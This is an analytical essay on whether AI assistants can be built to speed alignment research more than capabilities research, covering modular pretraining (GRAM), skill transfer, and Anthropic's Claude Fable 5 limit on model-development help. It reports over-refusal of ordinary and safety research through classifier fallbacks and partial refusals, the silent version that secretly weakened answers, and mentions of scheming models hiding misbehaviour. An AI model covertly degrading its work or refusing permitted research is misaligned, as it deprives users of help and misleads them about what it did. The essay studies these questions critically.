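A filtered model is no use to a vaccine researcher, and training a second model for her would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio, Anthropic and others, describes a way to get both models from one training run, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

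Each layer of a Transformer has a block of ordinary neural network as well as its attention heads. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks beside it, one for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the output of the combined block is

output = *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*h*) + *m*₅*E*₅(*h*)

where *h* is the input, *E*₁ is the main block, which always runs, and each *m* is 1 or 0 depending on whether that module is on.

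The main block learns from general text. In a fifth of those batches, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the main block learns to work with or without it. On virology text, the main block and the virology module both run. The module learns from every batch, but the rest of the model learns from only about half of them. Knowledge specific to virology therefore collects in the module, and a developer can remove that knowledge by setting the module's *m* to 0.

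Roland and colleagues measured success by a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means that the model predicts text on it as well as a normal model did after 60% of its training. In a small trial on children's stories, the ratio was 0.99 for a topic when its module was on and 0.61 when it was off. They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM nearly matched five separately filtered models with a fifth of their training compute.

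The models also stayed fairly weak in the removed subjects after retraining, about as weak as filtered models, while finetuning mostly reversed the effect of a method applied after pretraining. The test was much gentler than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens instead of 305 million. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data would recover part of what they had removed.

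GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the training text unlabelled, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. This is probably because, once the virology module has specialised, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too. This would help if the subject to be removed were machine learning, since nobody could label every relevant page.

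Removal became more complete as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they did tasks, and didn't test whether post-training would undo the separation. They also warn that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a wanted ability from an unwanted one if the two overlap substantially. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

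Programming in Lisp is the closest thing to a research skill in these experiments. Roland and colleagues chose Lisp to represent a niche language or a company's private codebase, and the model could lose it while keeping mainstream languages. But the model presumably lost only Lisp's syntax. Planning, testing and debugging a program are much the same in Python, and the main block would have learned those skills from all the other code.

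### How far reinforcement learning carries over

A developer building an alignment assistant would mostly be adding skills to a model, probably through reinforcement learning, and would want to know how much those skills also improve the model's capabilities research. The closest evidence comes from experiments that train a model on problems with checkable answers in one field and test it in others.

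Skills trained in one domain often carry over to others. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games improved little at the games but improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on cognition tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to run code while solving mathematics problems also did better in fields such as physics and biology, and gave shorter answers.

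*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares reinforcement learning in six fields. Models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other fields, but improved at logic, simulation and questions about tables mainly when trained on them directly. The paper suggests this is because pretraining data contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and reinforcement learning on almost anything helps draw out that knowledge. Scores on harder mathematics and code tests rose considerably less than scores on easy ones.

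This suggests that a large training differential would be hard to achieve. Pretraining data also includes a great deal of ordinary machine-learning code, so training on alignment tasks would probably draw out skill at writing such code as well. It includes much less about, for example, how to tell whether an honesty test measures honesty. If the same pattern holds, capabilities research would gain more from alignment training than the most distinctive parts of alignment research would gain from capabilities training.

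Training in one field can also make a model worse in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's average puzzle score from 9.07% to 24.08% with one set of problems and to 21.13% with another, but made its coding worse. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a more cautious measure, the accuracy a trained model can be mathematically guaranteed to reach in another field. The guarantee was better than for the untrained model in nine of twelve pairs of fields. Training on mathematics helped in every other field, by up to 25.9 points, but training in the other fields didn't help mathematics, and training on database queries made it about 4 points worse.

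Coding and puzzles both need careful step-by-step reasoning, but the same training improved performance on one and worsened it on the other. Two fields that share a skill may therefore not gain equally, and either one can gain more.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) helps explain why transfer is so uneven. Researchers trained two models on different artificial problems and tested both on mathematics. The model that was better at choosing an approach to suit the problem scored higher on the five harder benchmarks, while the one that was better at long mechanical calculations scored higher on the easier one. They concluded that a general preference for looking at a problem's structure carries over to a new field, but accurate execution still takes practice in that field. If the same holds for research, an agent trained on alignment would bring its general approach to capabilities work,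 but its practice in building honesty tests would not carry over.

All these tests use problems with right answers, whereas a research project takes days and often requires the researcher to decide what the problem is. The experiments therefore suggest that some leakage from alignment training is likely, but they don't show how large it would be.

### Agents that remember earlier projects

An agent can also improve without any change to its weights, by keeping its notes and code from one project to the next. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether this helps. Five agents, running models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked through series of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. In one condition the agent kept its conversation, files and results between problems, and in the other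 it started each problem afresh.

The main measure was the agent's best score so far, averaged over the whole time allowed:

*U* = (1/*B*) ∫₀ᴮ *r*(*t*) d*t*

where *B* is the time limit and *r*(*t*) is the best score, from 0 to 1, that the agent has reached by time *t*. Suppose two agents each submit one solution that scores 0.75, one after 3 minutes and the other after 12. Their averages are 0.675 and 0.45, a gap of 22.5 points, although they finish with the same result.

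Much of the benefit of memory was of this kind. All five agents had a higher average score with memory, by between 3.0 and 21.3 points. Kimi K3 gained the most, mainly because it reached its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner. Agents with memory led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly improved its final results, by 7.6 points. The others changed by less than one point either way.

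In a separate trial on energy forecasting, Qin and colleagues gave agents written summaries of earlier experiments, either from the same series or from an unrelated one. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated summaries improved final results about as much as the relevant ones. Agents sometimes applied an old lesson where it no longer held. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

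Memory is nonetheless one of the easier things to keep separate. A developer could let an agent build up notes on failed deception detectors and never show them to a capabilities team. On this evidence, the notes would save the agent time at the start of a project. The study allowed only half an hour for each problem, so it can't show how much that would help in a project lasting weeks.

### Training models to judge research

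Agents most obviously lacked judgement when they tried open-ended research, and several groups have tried to train parts of it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked language models which had done better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did about as well as chance. After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with help from a program that searches earlier papers, it chose correctly 77% of the time on 1,585 new pairs.

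On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%), while groups of five human experts, voting on each pair, were right on 22 (48.9%). This lead is suggestive but not large. On unpublished ideas that other researchers had gone on to test, the system got 21 of 33 right, a score that random guessing would match or beat about 8% of the time.

The 45 pairs covered alignment and efficient language models, among other topics, but the published comparison pools the topics, so it can't show whether learning to make predictions about one helped with another. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to smaller models, using 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards.

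There is better evidence on transfer from research plans. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a language model read thousands of papers and write down, for each one, the research goal and ten things that a good plan should include. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write plans of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model, which could see the ten criteria, did the grading:

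reward = criteria met / total criteria − penalty

The penalty was 1 if the plan was too long or in the wrong format. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not overlooking flaws.

For each of 100 goals, three machine-learning experts compared the model's plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. They thought its plans were better at ruling out rival explanations, but less feasible and less clear about how to carry them out. Nobody ran the experiments the plans proposed.

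Goel and colleagues trained separate models on machine learning, on medicine, and on recent preprints from eight quantitative subjects. The model trained on medical papers improved its machine-learning plans by 15%. Its plans for the preprint subjects improved by 17.5%, more than those of the model trained on preprints. Three stronger AI models graded the plans, and their agreement with human experts was modest (0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even so, the models had learned something general about what a thorough plan looks like.

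If lessons from medicine improve plans for machine learning, lessons from alignment would almost certainly improve plans for capabilities research, because those two fields are much more alike. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) offers similar evidence. It reports that a model trained on citation counts to pick out promising ideas also worked in fields it hadn't trained on.

All these methods need something to score, such as a benchmark result, a citation count or a list of criteria, so they don't yet train the judgement about indirect evidence that seems most specific to alignment.

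### What a developer could add or remove

The table applies these results to research skills. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tried any of this on alignment and capabilities research.

| Knowledge or skill | What a developer might do | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Remove it | Slows hardware work and hardly affects alignment research |
| Running training jobs on thousands of chips | Remove it | Slows large-scale pretraining, and some safety work on production models |
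| Pretraining recipes, such as mixes of training text | Remove part of it | Slows capabilities research, but alignment researchers need to know how models come to be as they are |
| Python, debugging, statistics | Leave it alone | Removal would cripple both kinds of research |
| Known ways that honesty tests and deception detectors fail | Add it | Helps alignment research much more than capabilities research |
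| Planning experiments and weighing evidence | Add it | Helps both |

Chip design is the best candidate for removal from a model, because it has its own literature and programming languages, and an alignment researcher can work for years without using either. Knowledge of large training clusters looks almost as separable, since the agents that reduced ten alignment failures needed only one chip at a time. But the agents doing capabilities research in PostTrainBench also needed only one. A model that knew nothing about clusters could still invent and test new training methods on a small scale, and someone else could then run the large training job.

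The results with supplied abstracts in *Deep Ignorance* also suggest a limit to removing knowledge from a model. A company that trains large models has manuals, code and records of past faults, and its engineers would give these to the assistant. A capable model could probably use much of this material even if it had learned none of it in pretraining. Removal would do more against outsiders who have no such documents. Because much of the knowledge about large clusters has never been published, filtering public text might not remove much of it.

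How well removing a skill works also depends on whom it is meant to stop. Only people who can change the weights could retrain the model to restore the skill, and most customers of a closed model can't change them in any depth. The developer's own capabilities team could switch a module back on whenever the company allowed it. For that team, the limit would be a matter of company policy, much like restrictions added after training, such as the limit on Claude Fable 5's help with model development.

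Adding knowledge, such as a catalogue of failed honesty tests, avoids most of these problems because nobody has to remove anything from a model that both fields use. The gain would probably come from unpublished failures, which alignment teams would have to write down first.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could use Goel and colleagues' method for a fairly cheap first test of the training differential. They could sort machine-learning papers into alignment, capabilities and neither, then train one copy of a model on alignment goals and another on capabilities goals. A third copy, trained on the same number of medical goals, would show how much of the improvement comes simply from learning to write better plans. Suppose the alignment copy improved by 20 points on new alignment goals and by 16 on capabilities goals, while the medical copy improved by 15 on both. The training differential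 would be 4 points, and at least three-quarters of the alignment copy's gain would have had nothing to do with alignment.

The grading might hide some of the difference, because it checks every plan against the same seven guidelines and so rewards whatever good plans have in common. The idea pairs that Wen and colleagues collected would make a stricter test, since the right answers come from experiments that people ran. Researchers could train one model only on pairs about honesty and jailbreaks and another only on pairs about cheaper or more capable models, then test how well each predicts results in the other's field.

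## Claude Fable 5 and the limit on help with model development

A developer can also restrict which requests a model will help with, without changing the model's skills. Anthropic tried this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with a limit on help with building large language models. Critics objected so strongly that Anthropic announced a different version of the limit the next day.

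### The target and the reasons

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners who defend critical software, and released Fable 5 to everyone on June 9 with four extra safeguards. Three covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is training another model on Claude's answers. The fourth covered what Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls frontier LLM development. The card's examples are building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure that spreads a training run across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic says this safeguard shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

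Anthropic set the limit mainly because Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though the company was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. But Anthropic was most concerned about people who don't follow rules, and a ban does little to restrain them.

Anthropic also connects the limit to the risk of a misaligned Claude. A model that secretly worked against its users could do unusual damage inside another company that trains leading AI systems. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely with Fable 5, and adds that the limit gives such companies less reason to use the model for serious AI research.

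After using Mythos 5 extensively, Anthropic judged that the model wasn't close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. The company also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. A model that meets neither standard can still save a rival a lot of time.

### The hidden version and its replacement

At first, Fable 5 gave weaker answers to the restricted requests without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's original description, which said Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, adding a pattern to the model's internal activity to steer it, or training a small set of extra weights. The launch announcement listed only the other three safeguards and promised that users would know whenever one was triggered.

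Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 0.03% figure is an average over all uses of Claude, so the effect on a few research groups could still be large. If the affected organisations were 0.1% of the total and sent 0.1% of the traffic, the limit would have affected up to 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). If they sent ten times as much traffic as the average organisation, it would have affected up to 3%.

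Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours and came from both AI safety experts and long-standing critics of the company. On June 10, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It kept the limit but made it visible. Anthropic's apps now send restricted requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Software that uses Claude directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has arranged a fallback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

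*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests a security reason for the secrecy. People testing a safeguard can tell from visible refusals whether they got past it, but they learn much less from a slightly worse answer. But the author asks why, in that case, Anthropic didn't also hide its cybersecurity safeguard, which seems more important to protect.

Secrecy is especially harmful in research. If a scientist has Fable 5 write the code for an experiment and the experiment fails, she needs to know whether the idea or the code was at fault. Users also can't report false positives they never see, so Anthropic would have lost a good source of corrections. Lambert, who works on open models and had been one of the most prominent critics, wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the hidden manipulation reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction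 would have.

### Withholding help and lacking a skill

Both versions of the limit left the model's weights intact, which filtering its training data would not have done. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5, which has the same weights, in their daily work.

The hidden version came closer to changing the skill itself, since Anthropic altered the model's capabilities while it was running. Anthropic reported that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. It said that the launched version caused no increase in distress, and that it expected little effect on anything except frontier model development. This implies that a developer can weaken one research ability without weakening related ones, which is close to the central question of whether alignment skills can be separated from capabilities skills. But Anthropic gave no measurements to support it, such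 as scores on interpretability or post-training tasks with the limit on and off. The failed prototypes suggest that separating the abilities wasn't easy, though the failures could have had a purely technical cause.

The visible version avoids the problem by switching models. A restricted user loses the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which is real but limited. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software engineering tasks, Anthropic reports 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also powered the agents in the study of ten alignment failures, so a rival whose requests fall back to it still has a capable research assistant that can write training code and run experiments.

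### Who the limit slows down

Some critics objected to the limit itself, whether or not users could see it. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic had chosen the opposite of the safe path. He said it was using its best model for its own research while withholding that help from others, so the most advanced AI would keep improving and Anthropic's power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

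*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a further reason that Anthropic gave the reporter. The company said the US and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that it didn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimizing their chips. This reason fits the inclusion of chip design better than it fits a general worry about the pace of AI.

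The argument about other developers' safeguards depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies it slows down, much like Bostrom's exception for responsible countries. People who trust Anthropic to use its lead well have a reason to support the limit, while others will see it as a way to protect the company's market. Because the limit serves both safety and Anthropic's market position, we can infer little from it about which mattered more to Anthropic.

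Howard proposed the reverse rule, in which the laboratory with the best model may not use it for frontier AI research but everyone else may. Another laboratory could then use the model to build a better one, so Howard was wrong that this rule would by definition stop the frontier from advancing. His complaint about the existing limit still holds. That limit slows capabilities research only outside Anthropic, and any effect on the overall pace of AI depends on how much of the fastest work happens elsewhere.

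### The border with safety research

Much technical safety work lies close to what Anthropic restricted. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* mentions interpretability and safety training during and after pretraining. The author had talked to many friends in safety research, and almost none of them could tell whether their work would trigger the hidden limit, which made them very hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. Making the limit visible let researchers know when they had triggered it, but did not change which work it covered.

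Even a pretraining pipeline can be part of a safety project. The researchers who filtered dangerous biology out of training data and those who built removable modules both had to pretrain their models from scratch. They needed code to process the text, spread the training over many chips and recover from crashes. A request for help with that code may look exactly like a competitor's.

Users' experiences after the change varied a lot. One researcher found Fable 5 unusable for anything that involved pretraining, even with toy models. Another used about two million tokens on interpretability work with small models and was never blocked. A third was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and thought the older model did the job well. A reader of Lambert reported that a question about why few people had followed up a 2012 reinforcement-learning paper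 was flagged. In a test reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 when asked "What is protein?", presumably because of the biology safeguard.

Nobody seems to have published a false-positive rate for the model-development safeguard. The nearest measurement is Anthropic's test of refusals to help with safety research, which used single requests for code with a clear safety purpose. Mythos 5 refused less often than any earlier model Anthropic had tested, and Fable 5 refused only slightly more often than Mythos 5. These results are limited evidence about the safeguard, though. Anthropic's list of corrections from June 11 doesn't mention them, so Anthropic probably ran the test before the visible version existed. The hidden version weakened answers instead of refusing, so the test wouldn't have detected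 it. Also, unlike the requests in the test, a researcher's request for help with a bug in the middle of a project may not mention safety.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. This figure needs the same caution, because Anthropic counted fallbacks from all its safeguards together. If Anthropic also ran this test before the change, none of those fallbacks came from the limit on model development. The result still shows that classifiers meant for dangerous requests can interrupt a large share of ordinary-looking technical work.

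Switching models may also lead to more partial refusals for safety researchers. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5 partly refused to help with safety research in 7.2% of cases, compared with 15.5% for Opus 4.8. If the same difference holds in ordinary use, a safety researcher whose request triggers the limit gets a less capable assistant that is also about twice as likely to partly refuse.

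METR and similar groups test how well models can do AI research, partly so that outsiders know when automated research becomes dangerous. These evaluators worry that a test of Fable 5 might measure the safeguard instead of the model, or a mixture of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. METR tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But one of METR's researchers later said that always having to work through Fable's safeguards would seriously weaken METR's ability to measure AI research skills. A participant in the same discussion said that Apollo Research, another evaluator, had no access to Fable 5 without the limit at the time.

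It is unclear what happened to the limit in later models. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas where the model has extra safeguards. It doesn't mention model development, which had a prominent place in the introduction to Fable 5's card, but Anthropic could have kept the safeguard without listing it there.

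### Where a filter can draw the line

Anthropic's three examples are about as different from most alignment research as AI work gets. The company was able to name these tasks and build a classifier for them, but without published error rates we can't tell how accurate the classifier is.

Anthropic didn't try to restrict the larger set of tasks in the middle, such as fixing training code, fine-tuning a small model, building an evaluation or analysing results. Rivals can presumably use Fable 5 for much of this work, including a good deal of post-training research. If Anthropic extended the limit to post-training, it would hinder more capabilities research, but it would also block safety researchers' work on refusal training, reward models and most of the methods that agents used against the ten alignment failures.

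*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's consumer terms, which ban using Claude to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". The author thinks Anthropic could use this wording to restrict any kind of AI research. That could include alignment research, since even a detector for deceptive answers is a small machine-learning model. In practice Anthropic enforced a much narrower rule, perhaps because the broad one would hinder both customers and researchers.

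A filter of this kind is also weak evidence of how far the skills overlap, because it sorts requests by subject and apparent purpose. Two requests can need the same skill even if only one of them mentions a pretraining run.

### Fuller access for safety researchers

A developer could instead decide who gets the best model. Lambert would have liked Anthropic to set up a programme giving academics, nonprofit staff and other outside AI researchers access without the safeguards. He accepted only one argument against it, that Anthropic wants to control frontier AI and so needs to know who its customers are. Others have proposed giving outside safety researchers and auditors the same access as a laboratory's employees, and called this one of the most urgent goals for the field.

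Such a programme could favour safety research even if the skills are identical. Suppose the newer model makes a researcher 50% more productive and the older one makes her 30% more productive. A safety group with the newer model then gains about 15% relative to a capabilities group with the older one, since 1.5 / 1.3 ≈ 1.15. This holds even if the model's training differential is zero. But the safety group gains nothing relative to the developer's own capabilities researchers, who also have the newer model.

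How much the programme would favour safety depends on whom it admits. Lambert's proposal covers AI researchers in general, many of whom work on making models more capable, so it would do more for open science than for alignment in particular. Selecting people by project would help, but the developer would have to judge whether each project counts as safety research, including borderline ones. It would also have to accept that some results will be useful to capabilities researchers, as happened with induction heads. Vetting also tends to favour established organisations over students and newcomers, who may have nobody to vouch for them. This will matter less to someone who expects a handful of groups to produce most of the benefit than to someone who wants dozens of groups to have access.

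Researchers who study a model also need different access from those who use it as an assistant. An interpretability team may want to see the model's internal activity or fine-tune it, which carries more risk of leaking trade secrets or enabling misuse. Another team may only want Fable 5 to write code without interruptions. The developer could grant this second kind of access more easily, and it would speed up alignment research generally.

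Both have precedents. Anthropic offers vetted life scientists a version of Fable 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, and it planned to do the same for cybersecurity. It doesn't appear to have announced an equivalent for AI safety researchers. METR, which evaluates AI models, says OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety restrictions.

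Developers may not be able to decide alone who gets access. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which archives the system card, reports that access to both models stopped on June 12 after a US government export-control directive. If governments treat leading models as controlled technology, an access programme will also have to meet their rules, and safety researchers in other countries could be the first to lose access.

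## How large a training differential could be

Access rules can favour alignment research even if the assistant is equally good at both kinds of research. Whether a developer should also try for a positive training differential depends on how large it could be, which nobody has measured. Arithmetic can narrow the range, because training a specific skill speeds up only the part of the work that uses it. The two models below use assumed values, chosen to keep the sums easy.

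### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose an alignment project takes 100 days. A fraction *f* of that time goes into work that needs specific skills, such as deciding what counts as deception, and the rest goes into shared work such as coding. A capabilities project also takes 100 days but uses only shared skills. A course of training then lets an AI assistant do shared work *s* times as fast and specific work *k* times as fast. The gains in speed are

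alignment gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*)/*s* + *f*/*k*)

capabilities gain = *s*

Take *f* = 0.3, *s* = 3 and *k* = 5. The 70 days of shared work shrink to 23.3 and the 30 days of specific work to 6, so the alignment project takes 29.3 days and goes about 3.4 times as fast. The capabilities project takes 33.3 days and goes 3 times as fast. Dividing one gain by the other gives a ratio of 1.14. (A ratio of 1 means a training differential of zero.) In general,

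ratio = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*/*k*)

The table gives the ratio for other values of *f* and *k*, with *s* still at 3.

| Share of specific work | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | No limit on *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| *f* = 0.3 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| *f* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.54 | 2.00 |

However good the training, the ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*), which is 1.43 when *f* is 0.3. Even if the specific work took no time, the alignment researcher would still have 70 days of shared work to do at the same speed as everyone else. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has made a similar point, that even an AI that designs its own successors would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over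 decades of use.

If *k* is less than *s*, the ratio falls below 1. This is the more likely result of easy training, since developers have no reliable score for the skills that set alignment research apart. In the extreme case, where training does nothing for specific work (*k* = 1), alignment research becomes nearly twice as fast, but capabilities research becomes three times as fast.

A higher ratio can also come with a smaller gain. If a developer somehow trained only the specific skills and left shared work as it was (*s* = 1, *k* = 5), the ratio would be 1.32, higher than the 1.14 in the first example. But alignment research would go only 1.32 times as fast, instead of 3.4 times.

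The value of *f* depends on the project. In the hypothetical deception-detector project, the specific steps took a few days and most of the time was spent on code, so *f* might be about 0.1. For a theorist it could be 0.9, which would make the ceiling 10.

It also changes as agents improve. Suppose agents have already made shared work ten times as fast but have not sped up specific work. The original 100-day alignment project now takes 37 days, 30 of which go to specific work. Measured in current hours, *f* has risen from 0.3 to 0.81, and the ceiling for the next course of training is 5.3. So a developer whose agents already write most of the code has more to gain from training specific skills than Owen's 2024 interviews suggest.

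### A bottleneck in capabilities research

The first model is unfair to alignment research in one respect, because capabilities research also has parts that training on alignment tasks wouldn't speed up. Knowledge of large computing clusters is one. Waiting for chips isn't a skill, but it has the same effect on the arithmetic. If these parts take up a fraction *g* of the time, then

capabilities gain = 1 / ((1 − *g*)/*s* + *g*)

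With *g* = 0.2 and *s* = 3, the capabilities project takes 46.7 days instead of 33.3, so its gain drops from 3 to about 2.1. The alignment gain is still 3.4, and the ratio rises to 1.59. The ceiling becomes

(1 + *g*(*s* − 1)) / (1 − *f*)

or 2.0 in this example. It also now rises with *s*. If training made shared work ten times as fast, the ceiling would be 4.0, because the capabilities team would spend most of its time on the part that hadn't changed.

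This helps alignment research only if training reaches its specific skills. If it doesn't (*k* = 1), alignment research has the larger untrained part of the two fields, and the ratio is 0.88 with *s* = 3.

Both versions of the model measure speed but not quality. A careless definition of deception might take an afternoon to write and ruin the project, and an AI with better judgement might prevent that without saving any time. The formulas also treat *s* and *k* as separate choices, whereas the training experiments suggest that learning to plan or weigh evidence in one field would improve work in the other.

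### Correlations across models

The second model starts from how much existing AI systems differ. Suppose researchers scored many systems on alignment research and on capabilities research, then put each set of scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two sets have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the difference between them is 1 + 1 − 2*r*, so its standard deviation is

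√(2(1 − *r*))

Nobody knows *r* for these two kinds of research, but it could be high, judging by the correlations between capability benchmarks. If *r* is 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference between a system's alignment and capabilities scores is 0.63. If the differences follow a bell curve, the two scores would be within 0.63 of each other for about two-thirds of systems, and about one system in 44 would score at least 1.26 higher on alignment than on capabilities. If *r* is 0.95, the standard deviation falls to 0.32.

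Like the benchmark correlations, these figures describe the systems developers have built so far and don't limit what deliberate training could do. Pupils' marks in French and German might also correlate at 0.8, since the same pupils tend to work hard at both, but a year in Berlin would greatly improve a pupil's German while barely changing their French.

The figures can also exaggerate how far the skills have separated, because unreliable tests lower the correlation between scores. If each test has a reliability of 0.8 (a fifth of the variance in its scores is noise), two identical skills would show a correlation of 0.8, and the whole spread of 0.63 would be measurement error. The correlation also can't measure the training differential, which concerns how much one system improves, because it compares the levels that different systems have reached. Measuring the differential requires testing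 a system before and after training.

### A forecast of which research speeds up first

One forecaster has tried to predict the order in which AI will make different areas of research progress ten times as fast as they do now. The forecaster expects most areas of capabilities research to reach that speed before most areas of safety research, but spent only about a week on the question and warns that the conclusion is very uncertain.

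The forecaster rated five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher number means that AI should speed the area up more easily. These ratings combine the forecaster's own judgements with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving more weight to the forecaster's. Averaging the published ratings within each group gives the following.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
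|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Labour, not computing power, limits progress | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little harm from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

The weighted averages are 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities, but the two groups overlap. Improving pretraining methods scored 5.37, below three of the five safety areas, because it needs so much computing power. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, and building the software that lets a model act as an agent scored highest, at 7.35.

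Much of the gap comes from the feedback factor. Without it, the averages would be nearly equal, at 5.94 and 6.02. The forecast therefore rests largely on the argument about feedback, and someone who thinks alignment researchers have decent substitutes for the tests they can't run has little reason to accept the ordering. The forecast also depends on a company's incentives and supply of chips as well as on skills, so a developer could achieve a positive training differential and still see capabilities research speed up first.

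The replies to the forecast mostly questioned how the factors apply to future systems. One critic argued that capabilities researchers will soon have a feedback problem of their own. Once AI systems do well on week-long tasks, running them on hard tasks to see whether a change helped becomes very slow, while many safety questions could still be studied with experiments that take minutes or hours. The critic made exceptions for efficiency work, where capability stays the same, and for pretraining, where researchers can use perplexity.

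The critic granted that the most natural test of alignment, running a system until it could easily seize power and seeing whether it does, would take an extremely long time. But the critic added that this test was never an option, and that many of the substitutes safety researchers consider are quicker.

The critic also thought it quite possible that the AI systems doing the research won't be scheming, in which case alignment research might keep up with capabilities research. The forecaster had halved the weight on scheming because of this uncertainty, and said that removing the factor entirely wouldn't change the conclusion.

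Another reply was that some research may benefit from quantity. Having many mediocre ideas about pretraining is not much use, but researchers studying how to catch a misbehaving AI system can use thousands of examples of an attacker inserting a hidden flaw into code, even if most would fool only an amateur. The forecaster accepted this as a point in favour of some safety areas.

In the first model, if 30 of every 100 days go into specific work, alignment research can't become ten times as fast unless that work becomes more than three times as fast, however quick the coding gets. Some developers share the forecaster's worry, including OpenAI, which writes that it can't assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace as it automates research.

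### Tracking the difference inside companies

Better estimates would need data held mostly by AI companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 ways to track the automation of AI research and its effects. They recommend three of these for comparing safety with capabilities research: evaluations, controlled trials and staff surveys. They suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up, partly because AI systems that hide their misbehaviour would make progress hard to see.

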